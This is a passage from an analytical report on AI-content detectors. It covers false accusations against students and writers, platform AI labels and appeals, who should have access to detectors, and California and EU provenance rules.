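The instructors' strongest complaint is that unauthorised AI use is widespread, though they call their evidence anecdotal, and that the university was buying more AI products and encouraging their use at the same time. In the admissions study, more than half of the 2025 applicants had a flagged essay despite a signed promise, which supports the instructors on the scale of the problem. A university that ignores this is also unfair to honest students, who compete for grades and places with classmates who didn't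 write their own work.

Davis recommends that instructors redesign their assessments to include parts that are secure against AI. The forum post points out that some courses can do this much more easily than others. An online course built around long essays can't easily switch to supervised writing, and instructors in such courses have the most reason to want a detector.

The memo also cites research in which people who often use AI recognised AI text better than novices did, but even these experts could wrongly suspect 4% or more of human work. In a class of 30 honest students, a reader with a 4% rate has a 71% chance of suspecting at least one of them, compared with 26% for a detector with a 1% rate. Davis concludes that a reader's suspicion, like a detector's result, isn't enough for a finding of misconduct. An instructor therefore also needs other evidence, such as drafts, invented sources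 or a conversation with the student.

### Who has dropped detectors and who has kept them

Vanderbilt University was among the first to turn off Turnitin's detector, in 2023. According to GradPilot's *How Universities Buy Turnitin and AI Detection Tools*, the university expected 750 false positives a year. That corresponds to 75,000 papers at a 1% rate, and Washington State later made the same kind of estimate. The University of Waterloo in Canada announced a similar decision in *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), after consulting its deans and several committees. But the science magazine Undark (2025) reported that the California State University system was still paying extra for the detector, because instructors wanted to discourage students from using ChatGPT and to detect it when they did. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use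 of students' work to train AI* (2026) describes a departure unrelated to false flags.

| Institution | Decision | Stated reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Turned the AI detector off in 2023 | About 750 expected false positives a year |
| Waterloo | Dropped the AI detector from September 2025 | Unreliable results and bias against non-native writers |
| Washington State | Cancelled the AI detector in February 2026 | False positives, student distress, results hidden from students |
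| California State system | Paid about $163,000 extra for the AI detector in 2025 | Deterring and identifying ChatGPT use |
| Southampton | Will leave Turnitin altogether after 2026–27 | Proposed use of students' work to train AI, an accusation Turnitin denies |

Davis names six more American universities that have barred the detector from misconduct cases: Berkeley, Colorado State, Indiana, Michigan State, Oregon State and Washington. Such lists combine different policies. Michigan State's guidance, as quoted by GradPilot, calls detector results "potential indicators" that should never be the sole basis for a finding, which restricts the detector but doesn't ban it. At Washington State itself, the forum post treats all detectors as prohibited, but the memo says that the university doesn't endorse any and won't accept one as the only evidence. An instructor could reasonably wonder whether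 a flag plus missing drafts is still allowed as evidence.

Some of the research behind these decisions is also getting old. Waterloo cites papers from 2023 and 2024 to support its claim that detectors are unreliable, but that claim fits the tools of that time better than current commercial ones. Humanisers are a stronger argument against current products.

Instructors can still use other AI detectors after their university cancels its contract for one. GradPilot lists Yale among the universities that disabled Turnitin's detector, but the professor in Rignol's case used GPTZero. If a university drops a fairly good detector without a clear rule on the others, its instructors may turn to less accurate free ones, with no record of who checked what. Davis warns that this can also violate students' privacy and their rights in their own work.

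### How often accusations are false

Nobody knows what share of accusations is false, and it can't be estimated from the court cases. GradPilot's tracker lists six American lawsuits, while Turnitin checked 33 million pieces of American university work in seven months. The students who sue have money, patience and usually a serious penalty to fight. They must also sue under their own names. Judges in both the Yale and Michigan cases refused to allow anonymity, ruling that embarrassment or damage to a reputation was not enough to justify it. An innocent student given a mild penalty, such as a workshop, has good reason to accept it and say nothing.

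Other cases end without going to court. GradPilot mentions a student at the University of California, Davis, who cleared himself in 2023 with the edit history of his Google document after GPTZero flagged his work. At the University at Buffalo, a graduate student's dispute over a flag led to a petition against Turnitin's detector with more than 1,100 signatures. News outlets cover cases like these because the student was probably innocent, just as they cover a flagged prize-winner because of the flag.

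Washington State's 33% is the share of accused students whom the boards cleared for lack of evidence, not the share who were falsely accused. Some of the cleared students may have used AI. Some of the other 67% may be innocent, if the supporting evidence was only a teacher's sense that the essay didn't sound like the student.

The proportion of innocent students at hearings can also differ greatly from the proportion among all flagged students. Suppose a university's detector flags 1,000 essays, and 50 of them are honest work. If all 50 honest students contest the accusation and only one in ten of the others does, 145 cases go to a hearing, and 34% of those students are innocent. The detector would then seem wrong a third of the time to a hearing board, and almost never wrong to an instructor who mostly gets confessions, when 5% of all its flags are wrong.

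Confessions don't reliably show that a detector was right either. Rignol argues that the threat of a year's suspension pushes accused students to admit to things they didn't do. A student who can choose between a workshop today and a hearing in two months may also confess falsely, and the university will then count the detector's flag as correct.

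## Results shown to the public

Members of the public run free detectors, see screenshots of other people's results, or see labels that platforms attach to posts. Someone who runs a detector knows which text they pasted in and how many others they tried. A screenshot may show neither, and a label may not come from a detector. A court ordered Adelphi to expunge Orion Newby's record, but a writer whom strangers accuse online usually has no record to clear and nobody to appeal to.

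### Writers accused of using AI

A writer can lose work over a flag even if nobody posts it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who sent a prospective client a writing sample. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw said she had written it all herself, but didn't press the point because the job was minor. The client hired someone else and told NPR that she had based her decision on experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. She now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas so that her writing looks human.

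Other accusations are public. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (September 2026) described a "crusade" against AI writing in publications. It reported that people credited Pangram with helping to stop a lucrative book deal and with exposing AI use at the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer describes being accused of using AI to write a year-old post about writers he admires. His accuser relied on Pangram, which had labelled a passage of about 300 words on the author Ta-Nehisi Coates 100% AI with high confidence. deBoer denied using AI, but got the same result when he checked the passage. He then paid for a licence and submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, which Pangram labelled 100% human, also with high confidence. When he cut the flagged passage into smaller pieces, he could get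 Pangram to label those as human too.

deBoer argues that these results contradict one another, and at face value they do. A detector may reasonably change its estimate when it gets more text, but then the result depends on where the person checking starts and ends the excerpt. An essay of 30 paragraphs, like deBoer's, contains 465 different runs of consecutive paragraphs. Most of them overlap, so they are far from 465 independent chances of a false flag, but an accuser can try many excerpts and post only the one that was flagged.

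A prolific writer also gives accusers more to check. deBoer estimates that he has published about 18,000 paragraphs since ChatGPT came out. If Pangram wrongly flagged one paragraph in 10,000 and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag among them would be 83%.

DeBoer's answer didn't settle the dispute. The accuser said he suspected only the Coates passage. DeBoer expects his critics to believe the result for the passage and his admirers to believe the result for the essay. He adds that he could respond as he did because he could afford the licence, has a twenty-year reputation and has no boss to worry about, and that most writers couldn't do the same.

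Results can also change when someone checks the same article again. The study of American newspapers identified AI writing in three *Wall Street Journal* opinion pieces. Requarth quotes the *Journal*'s James Taranto, who ran the pieces through Pangram's website and compared the results with the researchers' database.

| Author of the piece | Researchers' database | Taranto's check |
|---|---|---|
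| Blum | Mixed | 100% human |
| Spencer | AI | 44% AI, 56% human |
| Saphier | Mixed | 100% AI |

Spencer said that he doesn't use AI, though he shows drafts to friends. Blum said that he has ChatGPT check his grammar but doesn't paste in its output. Both checks found AI text in two of the three pieces, and a new version of the detector or a differently copied text could explain the changes, so Taranto went too far in concluding that such inconsistent results discredit any accusation based on Pangram. But anyone who had posted the database's label for Blum would have accused him of using AI, and the same tool later cleared him. A screenshot therefore needs a date, the detector's version and the exact text.

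Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, warned on X that many users seem to think the detector is perfectly accurate, according to the Korean news report *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다* (송, 2026). The report gives a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 for human writing, but says that Pangram gets only 65.17% of mixed texts right. NPR cites a more favourable test from June 2026, in which Pangram detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI writing. The two figures for mixed writing may measure different things, because noticing some AI text in a paper is easier than correctly labelling the paper as mixed.

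Accusers may also have motives other than promoting honest writing. *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (de Vignemont, 2026) discusses an anonymous X account that accused a Haitian-Canadian author of using AI. De Vignemont argues that the accusation was part of a different project, though it looked like a win for integrity. The title links that project to the French far right. A political motive affects whose work gets checked, even though it doesn't make a flag wrong. If accusers check only authors they dislike, all of their false flags will fall on those authors.

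Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model, which can mislead detectors that measure predictability. This may be why a detector in late 2022 rated a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. The effect also complicates the advice to test a detector on a columnist's old work. If a detector flags a column from 2015, that shows it can be wrong about the writer, but the cause may be that the column was in the model's training data, which wouldn't be true of a new column.

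### Why a retraction may not restore a reputation

A writer can rarely prove that they didn't use AI, even with drafts, so an accuser who withdraws a claim will often say only that the evidence was too weak. Some readers will conclude that the writer did use AI and that the accuser just couldn't prove it.

A retraction is likely to reach fewer people than the original screenshot of a detector's result. Suppose 100,000 people see the screenshot, 20,000 of them see the retraction, and half of those accept it. The retraction has no effect on the other 90,000 people. An anonymous account may never post a retraction.

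Even people who see a correction may not fully discard what they first learned. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clark and Lewandowsky, who found that deepfake videos continued to influence people despite warnings. The study was about fake videos rather than false accusations, but a reader who has seen "100% AI" beside a writer's name may also have trouble disregarding it after a correction.

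The detector is also still online. Unless its maker has changed it, anyone who pastes in the same text will probably get the same flag and may repeat the accusation without knowing that someone withdrew it.

A writer who used AI a little can make matters worse by admitting it. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it, whether or not disclosure was mandatory. LeeYouk also cites research linking people's scepticism towards headlines labelled as AI to the assumption that AI had done all the work. Readers may therefore assume that a columnist who admits to using AI for a grammar check used it for much more, which gives accused writers a reason to deny any use.

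Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that submissions suspected of being AI-written "should end in rejection, not an accusation." He had to close submissions temporarily in early 2023, after they had doubled from about 1,100 a month in 2021. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. A rejected author can still send the story to another magazine, but an author who is never told about a detector's flag can't respond to it.

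### What a platform's label is based on

A platform can label a post because the uploader declared AI use, because a provenance check found a mark, or because a detector flagged it. These are very different kinds of evidence. Some labels include their source, but viewers may have to open the post's description to find it.

On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well large platforms label AI content automatically. They asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down a street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. The researchers posted all of them to Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight videos to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. The last column of the table comes from a separate collection of posts from August.

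| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Detection methods the platform names | AI labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | Marks from Meta's own tools and industry standards | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | Marks from its own effects and C2PA records | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | None | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | Marks from its own tools, C2PA records and an internal system | 82% |

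Fifteen of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks, and those files accounted for 18 of the 23 missing labels. A provenance check could therefore have caught most of the misses. YouTube labelled a video from the generator Luma that had only a visible watermark, so its internal system may have recognised the video. The platforms also removed many of the marks after upload, which makes a downloaded copy harder to recognise elsewhere.

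The researchers uploaded no real photographs or videos, so their test couldn't measure the false-positive rate. A platform that labelled everything would have scored 100%. Public records don't provide the rate either, because the European Union's database of moderation decisions has no way to pick out these platforms' labelling decisions.

The labels were less common on deepfakes already in circulation. Only 14 of the 43 that the researchers found in posts on subjects such as war and elections had a platform label. A viewer who knew that 11% of these posts were deepfakes should still put the chance that an unlabelled post was a deepfake at about 8%. Deepfakes in the study had a median of 160,000 views.

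### Appeals against a wrong label

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 social media platforms between April and June 2025. Thirteen said they label AI content automatically. Only Pinterest and Vimeo described an appeal for people whose human-made work is mislabelled. Five platforms (Facebook, Instagram, Medium, Pinterest and Threads) said they use classifiers. Classifiers are the method most likely to flag work made without AI, yet only Pinterest, of these five, described such an appeal.

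Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Vimeo and YouTube said they may penalise users who repeatedly fail to disclose AI content. If a detector keeps flagging a photographer's real pictures as AI-generated, the photographer could be mistaken for one of those users.

These policies are more than a year old, and platforms may handle complaints in ways they don't publish. YouTube has since introduced its internal system, and Rijsbosch and colleagues report that creators can remove the labels it applies, but not labels based on more reliable signals. Honest creators can therefore correct the detector's false positives at once, but people who post deepfakes can also remove correct labels.

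### How labels change belief

In experiments that LeeYouk reviews, Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels that describe how content was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels about AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, while the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. A detector can support only a label about origin, so someone still has to check a post's claims before a platform can warn that it is misleading.

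Labels on images can also affect whether people believe the claims the images illustrate, even though the labels have no bearing on whether those claims are true. LeeYouk reports that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI images reduced belief in the claims they illustrated, whether the claims were true or false. Participants also became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. They apparently took a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the absence of one as a sign that it was accurate.

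These experiments tested people rather than simulated users. LeeYouk's own study also used people, but only 15 creators and 15 viewers. The creators recorded how and why they had used AI in images about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers used these records to judge posts, but those who thought well of the disclosure didn't always trust what the image showed. Viewers also questioned whether the automated detection shown beside the disclosure was reliable.

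Warning people that labels can be wrong may not help much, since stated error rates made little difference in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. A warning on a social media label might work differently. A more specific warning, such as "we found no AI mark, but most fakes have none", might work better than a percentage.

### Real material rejected and fakes believed

A detector that wrongly flags real evidence as AI-generated can lead people to dismiss it. The journalists in Mexico who got a false flag on an original photograph could ask forensic specialists for help, but someone who gets the same result at home may stop believing the photograph. The experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggests that viewers would also doubt a true claim if a platform attached the wrong label, because a wrong label looks the same as a correct one.

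The subject of a recording can also exploit such doubts, escaping responsibility by calling real evidence fake. This can work because people know that convincing fakes exist, and researchers call it the liar's dividend. The Ghanaian candidate dismissed his own speech as a deepfake without using a detector. If a detector had wrongly flagged the speech as AI-generated, he would have had a screenshot to support his claim.

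People can also believe a fake because nothing marks it as one. Rijsbosch and colleagues found fabricated war footage in their sample, and most of the deepfakes on such subjects had no platform label. One participant in LeeYouk's preliminary interviews described a parent who had shared fabricated footage and was hard to correct. It is unclear from the account whether the footage lacked a label or whether one would have helped. The participant had also begun to assume that content was synthetic, and the parent's trust in the fake may have contributed to this distrust of real material.

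Labelling more posts won't necessarily reduce both the harm from false labels and the harm from missed fakes. A platform that lowers its detector's threshold will label more fakes, but also more real footage. And as correct labels become more common, viewers may trust unlabelled posts more, including the fakes that the detector misses. Better provenance checks avoid part of this trade-off, because a platform can usually read more marks correctly without labelling more real photographs as AI-generated.

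### The case for public results

The public needs some way to check what it sees. Each deepfake in the platform study reached many thousands of people, few of whom could have asked a forensic specialist. Anyone relying on platform labels alone would have learned of only a third of the deepfakes on risky subjects.

In 2026 the publishing platform Substack let newsletter readers scan posts with the AI detector Pangram without leaving the page. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes Substack co-founder Chris Best, who argues that doubts about whether writing is real undermine trust in authors and threaten their livelihoods, including those of writers who use AI thoughtfully. One critic called the feature "guilty until proven human". Honest authors lose readers if nobody can distinguish their work from automated newsletters, but the feature could also lead any reader to accuse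 an author of using AI.

Writers can use the same tools before anyone else sees their work. If a passage gets flagged, they can save their drafts and prepare an explanation. But they may also rewrite good prose to lower a score, as McGraw now does with her punctuation. ProudlyHuman, which certifies human-made work, publishes its results more cautiously. The Reuters Institute reports that the company combines several detectors for text, sends less clear-cut cases to a human reviewer and allows appeals. Applicants see only the decision. If a work fails, the company says it could not confirm human authorship, without accusing anyone.

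Public results can also help readers question institutions. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* describes how the *Financial Times* added a note to a guest column after readers asked whether AI had written it. The newspaper conceded that AI had been used to shorten the column, although its rules prohibit AI in the writing process. Readers were asking the newspaper about its own rules, and it could check with the author. A mistaken question would have done little harm, so even a weak suspicion could justify asking. Posting the columnist's name beside a detector's percentage would have required much stronger evidence.

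### A Reddit community that judges images together

People can also pool what they notice. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied a year of posts on r/RealOrAI, where Reddit users discuss whether images, videos and recordings are real. In some posts the submitter already knows the answer and challenges others to guess. After 12 hours, a bot summarises the community's opinion and asks the submitter for the answer, so Elmas could compare the community's opinion with the submitter's answer for 285 posts.

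The community was right about 72.3% of the 285 items. It recognised 95 of the 119 AI items but also called 55 of the 166 real ones AI, a false-positive rate of 33%. Its verdict of "AI" had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4. Where 10% of images are AI-made, that verdict would raise the probability that an image is AI-made to 21%. The submitters supplied the answers used for scoring, so some of those may be wrong.

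The community also grew more suspicious, with the odds that it would mistake a real post for AI rising by about 16% a month. It probably got better at recognising AI posts over the same period. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but a growing share of its mistakes involved real posts. A photographer's real picture is now more likely to be mistaken for AI there than when the community was new.

More discussion may help if enough people give reasons. The majority of comments that gave reasons was right for 85% of the 27 posts with at least four such comments, but for only 45% of the 20 posts with three. These samples are small, so the difference could shrink with more posts.

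The kind of evidence also matters. About 70% of the reasoned comments pointed to visible or audible details, such as odd hands or blurred objects, and only 4% cited a search for the source. Of the bot's later summaries of whole discussions, 21% mentioned such a search. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the summaries concerned posts whose submitters didn't know the answer, while the guessing game discourages people from looking it up. But one user who finds the original photograph can correct a long thread of suspicious comments, and anyone can follow the link to check.

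## Open or restricted access

If only trained people could use AI detectors, strangers couldn't post a columnist's flagged article, and evaders would find it harder to test their fakes. The argument for restricting access has four premises:

1. A reader needs context to know what a flag means.
2. Trained readers, such as trust-and-safety analysts, have that context, and most other people lack it.
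3. People who act on a wrong flag without context do harm that is hard to undo.
4. Wide access to a detector helps people evade it.

All four are partly true, but each faces an objection that limits what it can justify.

### How much context a flag needs

If AI wrote 1% of news articles, 47.6% of the imaginary detector's flags would be right, and a reader who didn't know the base rate would probably trust them far too much. But there are better detectors, such as Pangram, which flagged only 0.08% of the human-written news articles in the audit by Jabarian and Imas. If it also caught 99% of AI-written articles, 92.6% of its flags would be right at the same base rate. The public could fairly ask why it should be denied a good detector because worse ones mislead people.

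Accuracy reduces the need for context but doesn't remove it. Where AI wrote one article in 1,000, only 55% of the better detector's flags would be right. Even a correct flag doesn't tell the reader whether the writer had permission to use AI. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* also describes a paradox: people are likely to trust detectors more as they improve, so the mistakes that remain are likely to be the most widely believed. The report's main concern is missed fakes. An editor may publish a video that has passed the best detector available, but keep checking one that has passed only a mediocre free tool.

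### Training and evidence

The claim about trained readers combines two advantages, skill and information. The skill is still an untested assumption. Analysts' access to account data is a real advantage, but other people have useful information too. A teacher who has read a student's work all term knows more about that student's writing than an outside specialist does. Someone who lives on the street shown in a flagged flood video may recognise the shops and know that the water reached them.

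Most people who paste a stranger's article into a detector have neither advantage, so this objection doesn't justify giving everyone access. It does suggest a better test for access, which is whether a reader can and will look at other evidence about the item before acting. A trained moderator who has thirty seconds for each post and sees only the post would fail that test.

### Mistakes inside platforms

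Restricting access would prevent many public accusations, which are hard to take back. But specialists make mistakes too, and a platform can make them on a much larger scale. If a platform ran the imaginary detector on ten million human-made uploads, it would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them. If it showed those uploads to fewer people without saying so, most uploaders would never find out. DeBoer could at least rerun the passage his accuser had checked and publish the conflicting result.

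A platform can remove a wrong label from a post for all its users, which nobody can do with a screenshot. But it first has to discover the mistake, and few platforms describe a way to appeal a wrong AI label. An outside auditor could run a sample of old, human-made posts through the platform's detector and publish the false-positive rate. Without an audit, nobody outside the company could tell whether restricting the detector had reduced the harm from wrong flags or only hidden it.

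Open access can also do harm when the detector is right. *Media Integrity and Authentication* describes an attack in which someone uses an image generator to turn a real photograph into a similar synthetic picture, has a detector correctly flag that picture, and then uses the result to claim that the original photograph is fake. An operator could make this attack harder by vetting its users. *Media Integrity and Authentication* concludes that only a digital signature on the original file reliably protects against such claims.

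### Evaders and smaller newsrooms

Unlimited attempts help evaders, but a detector can also be trained to resist them without being kept secret. In an experiment cited in the Microsoft report, researchers trained a detector on images altered to fool it. The success rate of attackers who could see only its answers fell from 41% to 2%. According to the report, this kind of training should stop less sophisticated attackers. A determined attacker might still find a new weakness.

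Restricting access also takes tools away from people who aren't trying to evade detection. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) draws on a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, held with WITNESS and about 50 organisations. The paper uses "detection utility" for a detector's effectiveness and "detection equity" for the fair sharing of both the tools and the capacity to use them, so that access doesn't reinforce existing inequalities.

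Technology companies make most detectors and keep some of the best for themselves. Journalists, courts and civil-society groups often have to use open or commercial tools, which people trying to evade detection can also get. Stray and colleagues see this as an imbalance between the technology sector and civil society, and between the Global North and South. Marginalised groups are especially likely to lack forensic training and helpful contacts. A newsroom in a small country may therefore have no better detector than the one used by the person who made a fake, even if a company elsewhere could identify the fake.

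The Microsoft report speculates that proprietary detectors could be around 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. It also cites research that found the precision of off-the-shelf image detectors was below 70% on difficult tests. These figures use different measures and different images, so the gap in quality between proprietary and off-the-shelf detectors could be larger or smaller than they suggest.

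### Six levels of access

Access can be partial. Stray and colleagues describe six levels, from most open to most restricted. The last column of the table partly follows from their descriptions.

| Level | What users get | What an adversary could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete access | Source code, training data and working software | Knowledge of the method and of fakes missing from the training data |
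| Software to run privately | Unlimited checks on their own computer | Unlimited tests that no operator can see |
| Open service | Checks through a website that anyone can use | Repeated tests, unless the operator limits them |
| Secured service | Checks through an account for vetted users | Tests from a stolen account until the operator suspends it |
| Detection on demand | An answer from an allied group that has access | Occasional answers, if the group accepts the request |
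| Developer access only | No direct access | Only what the developer's own actions reveal |

Detection on demand is the most useful of these for a small newsroom, because the newsroom can benefit from a strong detector without having an account or a forensic specialist. WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force works this way. However, the newsroom has to wait for an answer, and someone else decides which requests come first.

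Stray and colleagues also propose networks that provide training, run the software and vouch for organisations that want access. A local press association could vouch for a newsroom that no technology company has heard of. But it could turn away a newsroom that criticises it, so applicants would need another way to get access. Stray and colleagues do not test whether training improves decisions or say who should choose the people with access.

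### Why trusted users may not see a score

Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends limiting even trusted partners to an interface that caps their queries and returns only a label such as "fake" or "real", because an exact score would help people evade detection.

But the label also hides how strong a flag is, which honest users need to know. The table divides the imaginary detector's flags into strong and weak ones, using invented rates that add up to its usual 90% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate.

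| What the reader sees | AI-made items | Human-made items | Chance the flag is right at a 10% base rate | Chance at a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong flag | 80% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Weak flag | 10% | 0.9% | 55.2% | 91.7% |
| "Fake", with no score | 90% | 1% | 90.9% | 98.9% |

A teacher who sees only "fake" can't tell a strong flag from one that is little better than chance. The label alone is less of a problem for the journalist, because half of the clips are AI-made.

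The same report recommends more work on explaining detectors' predictions so that people rely on them appropriately. That conflicts with hiding the scores, because evaders could also learn what to change from the explanations that fact-checkers want.

A partial solution is to return "strong flag", "weak flag" or "no flag" instead of an exact score. Evaders could still see when a change turned a strong flag into a weak one, but they would no longer see every small improvement. The operator's specialists could explain important cases in person, and vetted users could get more detail than others. None of these measures removes the conflict. If nobody can explain a flag without weakening the detector, the flag is better suited to choosing what to investigate than to proving anything.

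The Microsoft report recommends showing the public only high-confidence provenance results and letting forensic investigators see weaker signals. Even open access to provenance checks carries some risk, because attackers can query a watermark reader repeatedly to learn how to remove or imitate the mark. The report therefore calls for safeguards such as several watermarks or unique keys. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, the group behind the signed-record standard, so it has an interest in promoting provenance. Its warning about watermarks is more credible because it weakens the case for the approach Microsoft prefers.

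### TrueMedia, OpenAI and Google

TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that ran a deepfake detector during the 2024 elections, moved through several levels of access in under a year. It first served vetted users such as journalists, then opened the detector to the public. In *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025), published on 7 January, TrueMedia.org announced that accounts would close after 13 January. Users had checked more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips.

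Publishing the technology made it more open in one sense, but a newsroom that had relied on the website now needed someone to run and update the software. People trying to evade detection could also study the published technology. In its closure notice, TrueMedia said it had accomplished its election mission and didn't mention evasion or false accusations, so the notice isn't evidence that public access failed. It does show that a small newsroom can lose a free detector with less than a week's warning.

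In 2024, OpenAI released an image detection classifier as a preview for researchers. In May 2026, it launched a public verification tool, which it says built on lessons from that preview. The public tool checks provenance, whereas the 2024 classifier was a detector. In July, OpenAI added an interface that lets other companies build the check into their own software.

OpenAI has gone back to restricted access for text. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermark detection as an early technology with significant limitations, and OpenAI is giving access to researchers first. A public check for images and a restricted one for text make sense if the text signal is less reliable. But the people who most often have to judge essays are not researchers, so they do not get access at first.

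Google offers two checks for its SynthID watermark. The public can use the Gemini app, while journalists and professional fact-checkers can apply for a more comprehensive portal covering images, audio and video. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* requires a corporate email address linked to a Google account and warns that Google may not be able to support organisations in some places for legal reasons. Google aims to reply within a few weeks to the applicants it selects.

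Applicants are asked where they work, but not whether they have forensic training. Freelancers can identify themselves as such, but the form doesn't accept personal email addresses, so many of them may be unable to qualify. A reporter who needs to check a video tonight can't wait weeks for an account. The Gemini app is a useful fallback for these people, and offering both public and restricted checks is fairer than offering only a restricted one.

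### What California requires

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) took effect on 2 August 2026. It required companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool that anyone could use to check whether an image, video or audio file came from the company's system. The tool had to accept uploads and links, report the provenance data it found and leave out personal information.

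Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the act doesn't cover AI-generated text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only public authorities can enforce the act, so someone harmed by a wrong result can't sue under it.

On 30 September 2026, California enacted SB 1000, which removed the user threshold after less than two months and took effect immediately, according to CalMatters' legislative record (2026). The act now also covers small companies whose systems are publicly accessible in the state. Companies may still limit access to protect their systems, and they may now also do so to prevent malicious misuse of the tool.

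SB 1000 also renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool checks for the marks that the act requires companies to embed in their output.

A separate amendment, as the legislature wrote it in 2025, requires online platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for standard provenance data, show users what they find and, where possible, not knowingly remove it. These duties start in January 2027. Viewers could then see a file's origin without visiting each AI company's website. People who found a picture on a smaller site would still have to check it themselves.

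### What the EU code opens to the public

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output and make the marks detectable. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

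Under the code, a provider must offer the public a check if they may come across its system's output. The check is free, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if running the check is expensive. Regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil-society groups always get unlimited free checks. If only a limited group will see the content, as with some professional systems, the provider may restrict the check to that group.

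Plain text is an exception. It loses any signed metadata when someone copies the words elsewhere, so the provider has to rely on a watermark in the choice of words. The code requires one in plain text longer than 200 tokens, the short pieces of words that language models process. Because these watermarks are less reliable, a provider may for now restrict the check to verified experts, including media, research and educational organisations with a legitimate need. A university might therefore get access when its students don't, even though the code doesn't require its teachers to be trained in reading the results.

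Forensic detection, the code's term for detection without marks, is optional. It is meant to recognise a provider's output after someone has removed the marks. According to the code, such methods were not yet mature enough to meet the AI Act's standards for effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Providers that offer forensic detection may limit its results to verified experts. The code also requires every result to state, where technically feasible, whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or forensic detection, so that readers can tell whether the detector found a mark or inferred the content's origin without one.

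| Kind of check | California | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Marks in images, video and audio | Free public tool | Free public tool if the public may see the content |
| Watermark in plain text | Not covered | Required for longer text, but access may be limited to experts |
| Detector that works without marks | Not required | Optional, and access may be limited to experts |

The EU rules also took effect in stages. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, but those already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Until then, an older system could legally produce unmarked content. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) says that signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark checks work together, so that people don't have to try every provider's tool.

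California's act and the EU code mainly open provenance checks to the public. Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram instead infer origin from the writing itself. Neither the act nor the code requires a company that only sells such a detector to open it to the public, publish its error rates or show a student the result. California's rules offer little help to a teacher with a flagged essay, and the EU's may offer only a restricted watermark check.

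That check could still help. InfoQ (2026) reports that the text watermark in Anthropic's Claude works across its website, developer interface and cloud partners, and doesn't encode the customer's identity or prompts. A match could therefore show that Claude produced a passage, but not who asked for it or whether the course allowed it. A missing watermark shows much less. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that editing can weaken the watermark OpenAI is adding to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. An honest student can't prove their innocence by passing a watermark check, since an essay that someone generated and then rewrote may pass too.

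### The accused person's claim

Even if restricting a detector is right in general, that doesn't justify hiding its result from an accused person. The reasons for restriction mostly don't apply to accused people, because they know how they made the work, are harmed if the flag is wrong, and learn little about the detector from one result.

Before the decision, someone who faces a penalty should see any detector result that forms part of the case. Otherwise they can't point out that the score measures a share of the text, that the instructor pasted in the assignment questions, or that the flagged passage is a long quotation. A judge or committee may not think of these explanations on their own.

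Along with the percentage, the institution should provide the exact text it checked, the detector's name and version, the date, the meaning of the score, the threshold, and whatever it knows about the detector's errors on similar writing. If it knows nothing about those errors, it should say so.

The EU code contains a useful model for part of this record, although it does not give accused people a right to such a record. Signatories must let users download a digitally signed result containing a hash of the content, an identifier for the checking tool and the time of the check. Because the hash changes when the text does, a student and a university could at least agree on which version of an essay the tool checked. The same format would work for an ordinary detector, but the signature would prove only that the detector returned the result, not its accuracy.

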